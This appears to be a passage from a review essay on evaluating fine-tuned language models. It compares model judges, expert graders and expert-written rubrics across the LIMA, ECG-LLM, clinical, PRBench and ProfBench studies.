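The steady score has several possible explanations. The two models may have been about equally accurate, GPT-4.1 may already have weighted accuracy heavily, or it may have missed the same errors under both sets of instructions. The accuracy-first version also dropped the instruction for the judge to write its own answer first, which could have made errors harder to spot. Yorke planted no errors, so the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. About a quarter of the prompts produced the same outcome in all 17 runs, but, as Yorke notes,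 this doesn't show that those outcomes were correct.

Changing the judge from GPT-4.1 to Gemini 2.5 Flash barely altered the overall score but changed the outcome on 38.3 per cent of prompts, about 19 points more than repeat runs of GPT-4.1 would explain. Many of these questions have right answers, so at least one of the judges must sometimes have been wrong. In *Style over Substance*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues found that even the newer GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash agreed with people barely more than chance would predict when assessing conversations among several speakers, though this tested social judgment rather than specialist knowledge.

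Better procedures can help. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that extended reasoning and explicit rubrics made judges' preferences more consistent, though a judge can be consistently wrong. For more direct evidence on errors, Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, had crowd workers, experts and models compare deliberately flawed answers, and kept a separate rating for each quality instead of one overall preference. This significantly improved the model judges' evaluations, particularly of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers'. A plausible explanation is that the models knew enough to recognise more of the errors once they had to consider accuracy separately, while many crowd workers did not.

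The benefit therefore depends on what the judge knows about the field. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model judges are generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. The study measured consistency without reference verdicts from specialists, so it can't give an error rate. But the pattern is consistent with judges relying on visible signs of danger, because bad financial advice can be as polite and well organised as good advice.

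## Tuned models graded by experts: instruction tuning and electrocardiography

Qualified people can find errors that a model judge misses by reading the answers and looking things up. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) took this approach with a model tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples. *ECG-LLM* (Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff, 2025) took it with Llama models tuned on the literature of electrocardiography, the recording of the heart's electrical activity.

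### LIMA's examples, long and short

Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned several base models, mainly Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used five datasets, which were LIMA, Dolly (15,000 examples written by Databricks employees), Alpaca and the medical set MedInstruct (52,000 each), and Tulu-V2-Mix (326,000). They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. They tested the models on 800 general prompts that Lin and colleagues had used for URIAL and 216 medical prompts.

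GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers, and four people with doctorates in science or engineering also evaluated some of them for $20 an hour. The researchers avoided crowd workers because Gudibande and colleagues had found them too easily impressed by style. The four evaluators had to read each answer they were given in full and check several sources for each factual phrase, which is far more checking than ordinary preference votes involve. Still, they were generalists, and their doctorates didn't qualify them to judge points of law.

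LIMA's training answers are long, and Ghosh and colleagues suspected that a model trained on them learns to write at length whether or not it knows enough to fill the space. They had GPT-4 shorten the answers, which cut their average length by about four fifths, and fully fine-tuned a second copy of the 7B Llama-2 on the result. The readers then sorted each pair of answers into one of five categories:

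| Readers' finding | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Both accurate, and the LIMA-tuned answer better because it was more detailed | 11.5 |
| Both accurate, with different information | 16.5 |
| Both completely inaccurate | 21.5 |
| Only the LIMA-tuned answer padded itself out with invented facts | 32.5 |
| Only the LIMA-tuned answer got the core facts wrong | 18 |

By this count, 72 per cent of the LIMA-tuned model's answers contained a factual error. Zhou and colleagues rated LIMA far higher. Their model was nine times larger, which probably explains much of the difference, but they may also have checked the facts less carefully.

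Some errors are obvious, such as when the LIMA-tuned model was asked for the smallest breed of dog and gave a list that includes Labradors. Others are harder to spot. When a user asks how to get away with a hit-and-run, the model sensibly says to stop and call the emergency services, but adds that helping the victim or making the call counts as an admission of guilt. A lawyer would immediately reject that claim, but a lay reader might well remember it as useful advice. An explanation of probability includes a nonsensical formula that resembles finance, adding an investment's rate of return to its "probability of ruin".

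The table probably exaggerates the benefit of the shorter training answers, because it has no category for pairs in which only the shorter answer was wrong. In one such pair, on why Apollo 13 failed, the LIMA-tuned model gave a ruptured oxygen tank as the cause, while the model trained on shorter answers wrote that the spacecraft crashed into the water and left its crew paralysed. Ghosh and colleagues print this example, but it fits none of their five categories. Two of the authors also reviewed every response "for consistency with expectations", a step that would not belong in a blind trial.

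Length alone could account for much of the gap. Suppose every factual claim has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. An answer with 20 claims has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one error, while an answer with 9 claims has a 37 per cent chance. The LIMA-tuned model's answers were a little over twice as long as the other model's, so it could have made more flawed answers without being less reliable on each claim. This distinction doesn't help someone who acts on the answer, but it suggests that the long style that probably helped LIMA win votes also gave it more chances to be wrong.

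No lay readers voted on these answers, so we don't know how many of the errors a crowd would have missed.

### What LoRA and full fine-tuning change

Ghosh and colleagues repeated Lin and colleagues' token-by-token comparison of tuned models with their base models, once for each kind of fine-tuning. Besides counting shifted tokens, they measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which expresses how far apart two sets of probabilities are. One form of it is

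$$D = \sum_x P_{\text{tuned}}(x)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(x)}{P_{\text{base}}(x)}$$

where the sum runs over every possible next token *x*. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the base model gives two tokens equal chances and the tuned model gives them 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

For the 7B model tuned with LoRA, the divergence was nearly 0.5 over the first 5 per cent of each sentence, but 0.13 to 0.18 over the rest. LoRA mostly changed how sentences begin, and the tuned model then continued them much as the base model would have. With full fine-tuning, the divergence started at about 1.1 and then stayed between 0.6 and 0.7, and the shifted tokens included ordinary content words as well as words like "However". The results were similar for small and large datasets.

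This complicates the superficial alignment hypothesis. The LoRA results fit it well, but Zhou and colleagues used full fine-tuning, and in this experiment full fine-tuning changed much more than format, even with 1,000 examples.

GPT-4 Turbo's factuality scores, from 1 to 5, also favoured LoRA. These are for the 7B Llama-2, with the MedInstruct models tested on medical questions and the others on general ones:

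| Training data | Examples | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 | 2.94 | 2.32 |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 3.30 | 2.46 |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 3.42 | 2.07 |
| Tulu | 1,000 | 3.48 | 2.13 |
| Tulu | 326,000 | 3.72 | 3.35 |
| MedInstruct | 1,000 | 4.63 | 3.44 |
| MedInstruct | 52,000 | 4.55 | 4.37 |

LoRA gained little from more data, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that it relies almost entirely on knowledge already in the base model. They also conclude that full fine-tuning degrades knowledge, but the table supports this less clearly. It contains no score for the untuned base model, so it shows only that full fine-tuning did worse than LoRA. Full fine-tuning also improved a lot with more data on two of the three datasets, which is hard to explain if each additional example degrades knowledge.

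Full fine-tuning and LoRA used the same training recipe, which may have been part of the problem. Mistral-7B scored 1.04 for helpfulness after full fine-tuning on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, almost the lowest possible score, compared with 4.30 after LoRA on the same data. Training very likely broke the fully tuned model, since losing some knowledge wouldn't leave it barely able to answer anything. Heavy tuning doesn't have to make a model less accurate. Meta's chat version of the 7B Llama-2, which had far more tuning, scored 4.34 for factuality on the general prompts, higher than any other 7B model in the table tested on them.

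The paper claims that a model tuned with LoRA on 1,000 general examples beats one fully fine-tuned on 52,000 medical examples, even on medical questions. GPT-4 Turbo scored the medical answers on factuality and four other qualities, and no clinician read them. At 70 billion parameters the LoRA model does score higher on factuality, 4.56 to 4.21, but at 7 billion the medical model is slightly ahead on all five qualities.

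### Where the invented facts came from

In a second study, the four readers marked phrases that were false or useless, then searched the training data for their origin. A model fully fine-tuned on Dolly produced the claim that Jim Henson created Superman. Dolly has a question about who created *Sesame Street*, and the answer includes Henson. The model also gave the Cheshire Cat as the smallest breed of dog, apparently because a training example lists famous cartoon cats. It dated Suetonius's *The Twelve Caesars* to around 100 BC, about two centuries too early. Dolly gives that date for Julius Caesar's birth.

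The readers traced an average of 87 per cent of 1,000 invented phrases from fully fine-tuned models to a training example on a related subject, but only 13.9 per cent of 500 phrases from LoRA models. Anyone who searches thousands of examples for a match will find some by coincidence. If coincidence were the main explanation, the LoRA models' errors should have matched about as often, because those models learned from the same two datasets, LIMA and Dolly.

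These figures concern the origin of errors, and the study does not give a human count of how many errors each kind of model made. Nobody removed a suspect example and retrained the model, which would be the best test of cause. The readers did try rewording the questions. The Cheshire Cat still appeared in the model's answers after two rewordings. When they asked who "is credited with the inception" of Superman, the model named Chester Gould, who created Dick Tracy, and the paper wrongly marks this answer as correct. The mistake got through even though the readers had doctorates and instructions to check every fact, and two authors reviewed their work.

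The findings support Gudibande and colleagues' warning that training a model to state facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess. Even a dataset as small as LIMA can contain many such facts.

### A cardiologist's verdict and the automatic scores

Ahrens and colleagues used an experienced cardiologist as the grader. Haverkamp, a co-author, works in a cardiology department, so he was probably the one who graded.

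The researchers started with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter "instruct" versions of Llama 3.1. The paper calls these base models, but Meta had already trained them as assistants. The researchers used another model, Llama 3.3 70B, to write questions and answers from passages in the medical literature, then fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 models on these pairs for two passes.

The paper doesn't state the number of training pairs, but the same documents yielded 27,774 multiple-choice questions for testing alone, so the training set was very probably many times larger than LIMA's. The tuning was light in that the researchers used a form of LoRA that trained only 3.7 per cent of the parameters. It came on top of Meta's much heavier tuning.

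They compared the tuned models with the original models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the original models plus retrieval. In retrieval, a program searches the literature for passages related to the question and adds the best ones to the prompt, so the model can take the answer from the text instead of relying on what it learned in training.

| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | Model judge's rank | Cardiologist's rank |
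|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, tuned | 88.2 | 0.427 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 70B, retrieval | 86.5 | 0.256 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 70B, original | 81.5 | 0.385 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 8B, tuned | 84.3 | 0.406 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 8B, retrieval | 85.0 | 0.348 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 8B, original | 73.0 | 0.354 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.7 | 0.366 | 1 | 1 |

The multiple-choice column covers 534 questions checked by an expert. Models share a rank when the difference between them isn't statistically significant. The cardiologist's rank is the median over two sets of questions.

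Tuning raised scores on every automatic measure. The tuned 8B model gained 11 points on multiple choice and, according to the model judge, answered about 50 more of 417 open questions correctly. The cardiologist's rankings show no gain at either size. Word overlap agreed least with the cardiologist. It ranked the 70B model with retrieval last of the seven, although the cardiologist ranked that model joint first. Word overlap favoured the tuned models, which had learned to write like the reference answers.

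However, the cardiologist graded answers to different questions from those used by the automatic methods. The multiple-choice questions, the reference answers and the judge's 417 questions all came from the documents that supplied the training data, and a model had written the original versions in much the same way as that data. The cardiologist wrote 50 new questions. Ten asked for facts, like the training questions, and on these the tuned models did as well as the original models or better and never gave a completely wrong answer. The other 40 asked for lists or for relationships between findings. On these the tuned models were no better than the original models or slightly worse, and each gave more completely wrong answers than the model it was tuned from.

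So the cardiologist and the judge may not have disagreed about what makes a good answer. Tuning seems to have taught the models to answer one kind of question, and only the cardiologist asked another kind. Testing this would require having the judge grade answers to the 40 hard questions, or having the cardiologist grade answers to the 417. The choice of questions may be a large part of what an expert contributes, because a specialist knows what people in the field need to ask, and a benchmark made from the training documents can't supply that knowledge.

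The evidence is also weak in other ways. One cardiologist wrote the questions and graded the answers, and the paper doesn't report whether he knew which model had written each one. A set of 40 questions can reveal only fairly large differences.

### A judge that failed correct answers

The model judge was DeepSeek-R1. It didn't choose between two answers, as a judge on a chat benchmark does. It saw the passage behind each question and decided whether an answer was correct. Ahrens and colleagues gave the expert 20 of its verdicts to check:

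| Judge's verdict | Expert: correct | Expert: partly correct | Expert: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (13 answers) | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Incorrect (7 answers) | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The expert and the judge, DeepSeek-R1, agreed on 16 of the 20 answers (80 per cent). The expert confirmed every answer the judge had passed, but also fully accepted three of the seven it had failed and partly accepted a fourth. This is the opposite error to the one in the maths comparison, where GPT-4o favoured wrong answers. An automatic grader can therefore make a tuned model look either worse or better than it is.

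With only 20 answers, these rates are imprecise. The true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent, and the share of failed answers that were really correct could be from about 15 to 75 per cent. Even though all 13 passed answers were confirmed, the judge could still be wrong on a quarter of the answers it passes.

All 20 answers also came from a single version of the tuned 8B model, which is not the version in the main results. The check shows that the judge marked this model too harshly, but not that it was harsher on tuned models than on others. A strict judge changes the ranking only if it is stricter with some models than with others, for instance because they phrase correct answers in ways that don't resemble the reference. If one model passes on 300 of the 417 questions and another on 250, and the judge is wrong about three sevenths of each model's failures,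 the corrected totals are about 350 and 322. The gap shrinks from 50 to less than 30, but the order stays the same.

In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) report that in early tests their scoring program marked correct multiple-choice answers wrong when a model ignored the formatting instructions. Smaller models and medically tuned ones ignored those instructions more often, so the program would have understated the performance of the models whose tuning it was supposed to assess. Warner and colleagues rewrote it to accept a letter, the full text of the answer, or both. They also noticed that some new models had enough knowledge to correct poor reference answers. A judge that trusts the reference would presumably count those corrections against the models.

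### Medical models and the models they came from

Broader comparisons have produced conflicting results on whether medical training helps at all. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models with the general models they were built from. Earlier studies had often used one fixed prompt for every model, or compared a medical model with an unrelated one. Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model separately and tested whether each difference was statistically significant.

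Most of the medical models' advantage disappeared. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model did significantly better in 26.7 per cent of comparisons, significantly worse in 56.7 per cent, and tied in the rest. When the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on a test's training questions, the medical models' advantage in accuracy averaged 1.6 per cent on medical knowledge questions and was not significant on clinical notes.

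Exam questions resemble the textbooks and journal articles that developers use to train models on medicine, while clinical notes are full of abbreviations and grammatical errors. Jeong and colleagues included questions based on notes because a high exam score may not mean that a model is useful in a clinic. Ahrens and colleagues' tuned models had likewise gained most on questions that resembled their training data.

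*Medmarks*, from May 2026, is more favourable to medical fine-tuning. Warner and colleagues tested 61 models, including six recent medical ones, on 30 medical benchmarks, and found that the medical models almost always outperformed their general-purpose counterparts. They left out older medical models because they considered them badly outdated, so the disagreement may partly reflect improvements in how developers train such models. The newer study is a better guide to current models, but it does not overturn the finding that earlier claims of improvement relied on weak comparisons.

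The leaderboards in *Medmarks* also show that a ranking can depend on the test. Baichuan M3 is a medical model with 235 billion parameters, and Qwen3 235B Thinking is a general model of the same size. On the benchmarks with checkable answers, the general model was slightly ahead, with an average win rate of 0.603 against 0.598. On the open-ended benchmarks, which model judges scored, the medical model led by 0.568 to 0.516. It may be better at writing out clinical answers, but the judges may also have given it higher scores for its style. Having a panel of clinicians grade the same answers would be the natural way to find out.

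Medical training can also make a model overconfident. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared UltraMedical, a medical model from the Llama-3.1-8B family, with its general-purpose counterpart on two tests of medical jargon. UltraMedical scored lower on both and was more overconfident about specialist terms. The study's analysis of the models' internal components suggests that fine-tuning made UltraMedical rely too heavily on the components that respond to jargon, rather than reorganising its knowledge. A patient reading fluent, confident medical vocabulary would have little reason to suspect these weaknesses.

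None of these comparisons directly tests light tuning. Most of the ten older medical models were further trained on large collections of medical text. All three studies also relied on answer keys, model judges or purpose-built tests rather than specialists reading the answers.

### The missing test

A brief search found no study in which specialists graded a model tuned on about 1,000 examples on open questions from their own profession, though one may well exist. Among the closest matches, Ghosh and colleagues used about that much data, but their readers were generalists and their human studies used everyday questions. Ahrens and colleagues had a specialist and professional questions, but they started from finished assistants and almost certainly used far more data. In *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models*, physicians evaluated three models before and after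 LoRA fine-tuning, but the training records came from about 16,500 patients.

A direct test would tune one copy of a base model on a thousand good examples and another copy much more heavily. Specialists would write questions from their own practice and grade the answers without knowing which model had produced them. Lay readers would vote on the same answers in pairs, to show which errors a chat benchmark would have caught. Ahrens and colleagues' cardiologist graded at least seven systems on 50 questions each, so a few specialists in different fields could probably write the questions and grade the answers within weeks.

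## Specialists, model judges and expert-written checklists in medicine, law and finance

A few specialists can grade a handful of models on 50 questions, but a benchmark has to cover dozens of models and repeat the grading with each new release, so its operators would like a cheaper grader. They can ask a model judge to compare two answers, as a specialist would, or have specialists write a rubric for each question and ask the judge only to tick off its items. So far, model judges seem to be fairly good substitutes for specialists at ticking off rubric items but poor ones at comparing answers.

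### Physicians and real clinical questions

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used questions that physicians asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, during one week in June 2026. The questions included whether oral fluconazole is contraindicated in pregnancy and what size separates a pulmonary nodule from a mass. A language model lightly reworded each question to remove identifying details.

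The graders were 149 practising US physicians, who compared answers to questions from their own specialties, with 620 questions across 30 specialties in total. The answers came from OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models with web search (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Physicians saw two answers in random order and identical formatting, without the systems' names, and said which was better on each of five qualities or rated them about equal. The main analysis uses the two thirds of physicians who saw the answers without citations, since citations might reveal which system wrote an answer.

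The table gives each system's win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost:

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness | Source quality | Completeness | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 24.7 | 29.6 | 38.8 | 30.9 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | 3.5 | −2.7 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 | −3.8 | −8.6 |
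| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 | −30.2 | −18.0 |

The physicians were qualified, but they judged quickly. The median comparison took 127 seconds, in which a physician had to read two long answers and rate them on five qualities. The Berkeley graduate students who rechecked Chatbot Arena's votes took longer. Two minutes may be enough to catch a serious error, because a gastroenterologist can spot a wrong statement about gastroenterology without looking anything up, but few of the physicians can have checked a dose or a reference.

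Some of the ratings look like general impressions. OpenEvidence had its largest lead on source quality, among physicians who couldn't see its citations. An answer can name a guideline in its text, so they had some basis for rating the sources, but it's hard to believe that they were judging the sources alone.

Accuracy judgments also varied with answer length. Claude's win difference on accuracy was +7.1 when its answer was the longer one and −20.9 when it was the shorter, and the other two general-purpose models showed similar swings. Longer answers may have been more accurate, or specialists may share some of the crowd's preference for length. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83 per cent of its comparisons, which probably helps explain why it came last. OpenEvidence stayed ahead even when its answer was shorter.

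The authors work at universities and hospitals, including the University of California, San Francisco, Harvard Medical School and Stanford, and none is affiliated with OpenEvidence. But the company helped design the data collection, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid the participants. Of the physicians emailed, 1.2 per cent completed the evaluation. About half of those had OpenEvidence accounts, and they favoured its accuracy more strongly (+33.8) than those without accounts did (+22.6). Feng planned the analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which. Any bias is therefore more likely to come from the choice of questions and physicians than from the statistics.

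The choice of questions may matter most. On 187 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy fell to 14.1. By contrast, a study in *Nature Medicine* the same month found that general-purpose models beat specialised tools, including OpenEvidence, on several clinical qualities. Feng and colleagues point out that this study took its questions from an organisation's ChatGPT service and had 12 physicians from one institution score each answer separately against a standard rubric. Physicians graded the answers in both studies, and in each one the kind of system that supplied the questions came out ahead.

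### Model judges on the same comparisons

Feng and colleagues then had the three general-purpose models rate the same pairs of answers on the same five qualities. The models' ratings mostly matched the physicians' in putting OpenEvidence first, but the order of the other systems differed.

To measure this, the researchers ranked the four systems by win difference, once from a judge's verdicts and once from the physicians', and calculated Kendall's tau. Four systems form six pairs. Tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1, and random rankings average 0. The published figures are averages, evidently over the five qualities, because each is a whole number of fifteenths, as an average of five such values must be. Five qualities make 30 pairs in all, so the averages can be turned back into counts:

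| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| Panel of models | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

Putting OpenEvidence first on every quality would be enough for a judge to get 15 pairs right. The panel got only 14, so it must have ranked another system above OpenEvidence at least once. If Gemini put OpenEvidence first every time, it got only 7 of the 15 pairs among the other three systems right, which is no better than chance.

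GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, particularly on accuracy and clinical usefulness, while the physicians ranked them last. A panel of several judges, a common remedy for this kind of bias, did worse than Gemini or Claude alone.

The low correlations somewhat exaggerate the problem. Claude and Gemini were practically tied on accuracy, so another group of physicians might well have ranked them in the opposite order. A judge that did so would have a lower correlation without having made a real mistake. A fair ceiling would be the agreement between rankings from two random halves of the physicians, which anyone can calculate from the public ratings. The judges also ran with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more.

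Feng and colleagues also describe the judges as overconfident, because their win differences were more extreme than the physicians'. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it told the judges to reserve ties for answers that were "genuinely indistinguishable". The physicians used ties freely, rating OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5 about equally accurate in 40 per cent of the comparisons between the two.

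### Criteria written by lawyers and finance professionals

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) made the model judge's task easier in *PRBench*. They recruited 182 professionals to write 500 law tasks and 600 finance tasks, based on their own work or their clients' questions. The lawyers needed a law degree, and the finance contributors needed a master's degree, a CFA (a professional qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years' experience.

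Each expert then wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria for their task, with weights from −10 to 10, and a second expert reviewed it. Every criterion must be answerable with yes or no and contain all the information a grader needs. For example, in a task about keeping a bank liquid in a crisis, one criterion requires the answer to define the liquidity ratio as high-quality liquid assets divided by 30 days of stressed net cash outflows. Negative weights penalise faults, such as discussing a section of the tax code that doesn't apply.

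A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the score for an answer is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where *w* is a criterion's weight and *I* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The bottom line adds up only the positive weights, so an answer that does everything right and nothing wrong scores 100 per cent.

Take an invented legal question with four criteria, and two answers to it:

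| Criterion | Weight | Fluent answer | Terse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the governing rule | +10 | no | yes |
| Applies the rule to the client's facts | +8 | yes | yes |
| Has a clear structure | +3 | yes | no |
| Misstates the filing deadline | −8 | yes | no |
| Score (of 21) | | 3 (14%) | 18 (86%) |

The fluent answer is neatly organized and applies the right rule without naming it, but it gives the client the wrong deadline. It would have a good chance of winning a vote among lay readers. Under the rubric, it earns only 3 points for neatness and loses 8 for the wrong deadline. The judge doesn't need to know the law, because a properly written criterion would include the correct deadline.

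### Why judges do better with a rubric

To choose a judge, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models grade the same answers, written by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 101 tasks. They compared the graders' verdicts on each criterion using Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of verdicts on which the graders agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If two graders each tick half the criteria, they would agree on 50 per cent of verdicts by chance. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

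The best model judges agreed with the two experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Agreement with the experts averaged 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.603 for o4-mini, compared with 0.589 between the experts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was somewhat lower, at 0.535. On this test, o4-mini could replace a second expert, and Akyürek and colleagues chose it as their judge because it is cheap.

The likely reason is that the rubric already contains the expertise. A lawyer has decided beforehand which rule governs the case, what follows from it and how much each point matters, so the model judge only has to find those points in the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, places PRBench's among those based on professional standards such as statutes and financial guidelines. Other rubrics only restate what the prompt asks for,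 and a model judge using one would still have to supply any specialist knowledge itself.

PRBench's 0.60 and the clinical study's 0.467 are not directly comparable, because kappa measures agreement on single yes-or-no verdicts, while tau compares the order of four systems after hundreds of verdicts. A judge's errors change that order only if they favour some systems over others, so a few errors that all favour one system can distort the ranking more than many that cancel out.

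The closest comparison to PRBench's 0.589 in the clinical study is how well the physicians agreed with one another. Their kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the qualities and only 0.09 on ease of checking. This suggests that a rubric makes experts more consistent as well, though the physicians used a five-point scale and a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

### Grading without seeing the question

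*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) went further and didn't show the judge the question. The judge received one answer and one criterion, and replied yes or no. The benchmark has 80 tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, each the sort of assignment a professional might give a junior colleague. In one, the model must write an investment memo on how an international fund raised money for vaccines on the capital markets.

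Wang and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which is close to the percentage of correct verdicts when about half the criteria are met. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.2 and GPT-4.1 scored 76.3. Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model, still scored 73.2, which suggests that applying the criteria does not take much expertise.

However, the rubric doesn't supply everything a judge needs. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 90 on the physics criteria but only 68 on the chemistry ones. When two more annotators with the same expertise regraded 1,127 verdicts, the human graders agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.912. PRBench's two best judges had a macro-F1 of about 80, hardly better than ProfBench's, but they matched PRBench's experts because those experts disagreed with each other much more often. Whether a judge is "as good as an expert" therefore depends a good deal on how consistent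 the experts are.

A judge's errors can also distort a ranking if they fall unevenly across models. DeepSeek-R1 had marked several correct cardiology answers as wrong, but that check covered only one model. Wang and colleagues measured how much more or less often each judge ticked a criterion than the human annotators did, for answers from each of three models. They then took the gap between the highest and lowest of those three differences. For the small GPT-4.1-nano the gap was 13.8 percentage points, because it was much harsher on OpenAI's o3 than on the other two models, and a gap that large could easily reverse a ranking.

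GPT-OSS-120B, the judge that Wang and colleagues adopted, had a gap of only 0.5 points. Its total scores for the three models were within about 1.3 points of the totals from human verdicts, even though it got a fair number of individual verdicts wrong. Wang and colleagues chose it from dozens of candidates partly because its gap on these answers was small, so it may be less even-handed with models it has not yet graded.

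### Open-weight and lightly tuned models

Developers publish the weights of some models for anyone to download and keep those of others private. On ProfBench in 2025, the best private model, GPT-5, earned 65.9 per cent of the available credit, while GPT-OSS-120B, the best open-weight reasoning model, earned 54.9 per cent. The gap between the two groups varied by field:

| Field | Lead of private models over open-weight ones (points) |
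|---|---|
| Physics | under 1 |
| Chemistry | 9.2 |
| Consulting | 9.6 |
| Finance | 15.0 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that developers of open-weight models may have concentrated on maths and coding benchmarks, which require much the same problem-solving as physics. An overall score would have hidden this pattern.

The best PRBench scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, and 0.39 and 0.37 on the hardest tasks. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led, with the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B close behind the private models. GPT-5 scored 67.2 per cent on HealthBench, which also uses rubrics and a model judge and has 5,000 samples and more than 48,000 criteria. All these scores date from 2025, and the clinical study already used newer models, so the scores are a better guide to where models differ than to how good they are now.

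Rubrics can also show quite precisely where a model is weak. When Akyürek and colleagues sorted their criteria by required skill, GPT-5 scored 0.64 on a group about corporate and international tax law, and Grok-4 scored 0.16. A general win rate could not have revealed this difference, which matters to a company choosing a model for tax work.

None of this evidence comes from lightly tuned models. ProfBench compares finished assistants with extensive post-training, and Akyürek and colleagues discuss models of the same kind. OpenEvidence isn't an example of light tuning either, since Feng and colleagues attribute its lead to substantial engineering and customisation.

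Testing a lightly tuned model on PRBench would be fairly easy, because the tasks are public and at least half of them consist of a single message. ProfBench would suit an early model like LIMA less well, because its prompts come with source documents longer than the original LLaMA's context window. Only 3 per cent of ProfBench's criteria concern style, so a model that had learned mostly style from its thousand training examples would gain little from that style.

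### Errors that no criterion mentions

A rubric can only penalise what its author thought of. If the lawyer in the invented example had forgotten about the deadline, the fluent answer would have scored 11 out of 21, or 52 per cent, instead of 14 per cent, though the advice would have been just as harmful. A court case that the model made up would not lower the score unless some criterion covered it. A general criterion such as "contains no false statements of law" would help, but the judge would need enough legal knowledge to apply it. ProfBench's weights run from 1 to 4, so an answer there can miss points for leaving something out but can't lose points for adding something false.

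Feng and colleagues object to rubrics for a related reason. A rubric fixes in advance what makes an answer good, whereas a physician comparing two answers can respond to whatever is in them. This is an advantage when an answer is right or wrong in a way nobody expected. But a specialist who spends two minutes on a comparison can forget to check the deadline, and a written criterion ensures that someone checks it.

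The experts don't always agree on the criteria either. When independent experts reviewed PRBench's rubrics, they accepted 93.9 per cent of the criteria. A typical rubric has 16 or 17 criteria, so about one per task is in dispute on average. Some of these may be mistakes, and others may be points on which good lawyers differ. Experts probably disagree much more about matters of taste, such as the quality of fiction.

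Rubrics may also favour long answers, since an answer that mentions more can meet more criteria. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing GPT-5's verbosity setting and found a small effect. Its score fell from 65.2 to 62.2 at the low setting, where answers were 31 per cent shorter, and rose to 66.3 at the high setting, where they were 32 per cent longer.

### Judges validated by people without expertise

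Researchers usually validate a model judge by comparing its choices with people's. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained two base models on answers from the Reddit forum AskEngineers and tested how well the training carried over to cooking questions from AskCulinary. The tuning was light in that they used LoRA, which trains relatively few weights. GPT-5-nano judged which of two answers was more helpful.

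To check GPT-5-nano's judgments, volunteers compared 60 pairs of answers from each forum. On the engineering questions, individual volunteers agreed with GPT-5-nano 62 to 78 per cent of the time and with each other 69 per cent of the time on average, so the model met the usual standard of agreeing with people about as often as they agree with each other. The volunteers didn't need expertise in engineering or cooking, however, so the check shows only that GPT-5-nano's choices roughly match a lay reader's. This standard was also not demanding, because the volunteers' agreement with each other on the engineering questions was low after accounting for chance (kappa = 0.25).

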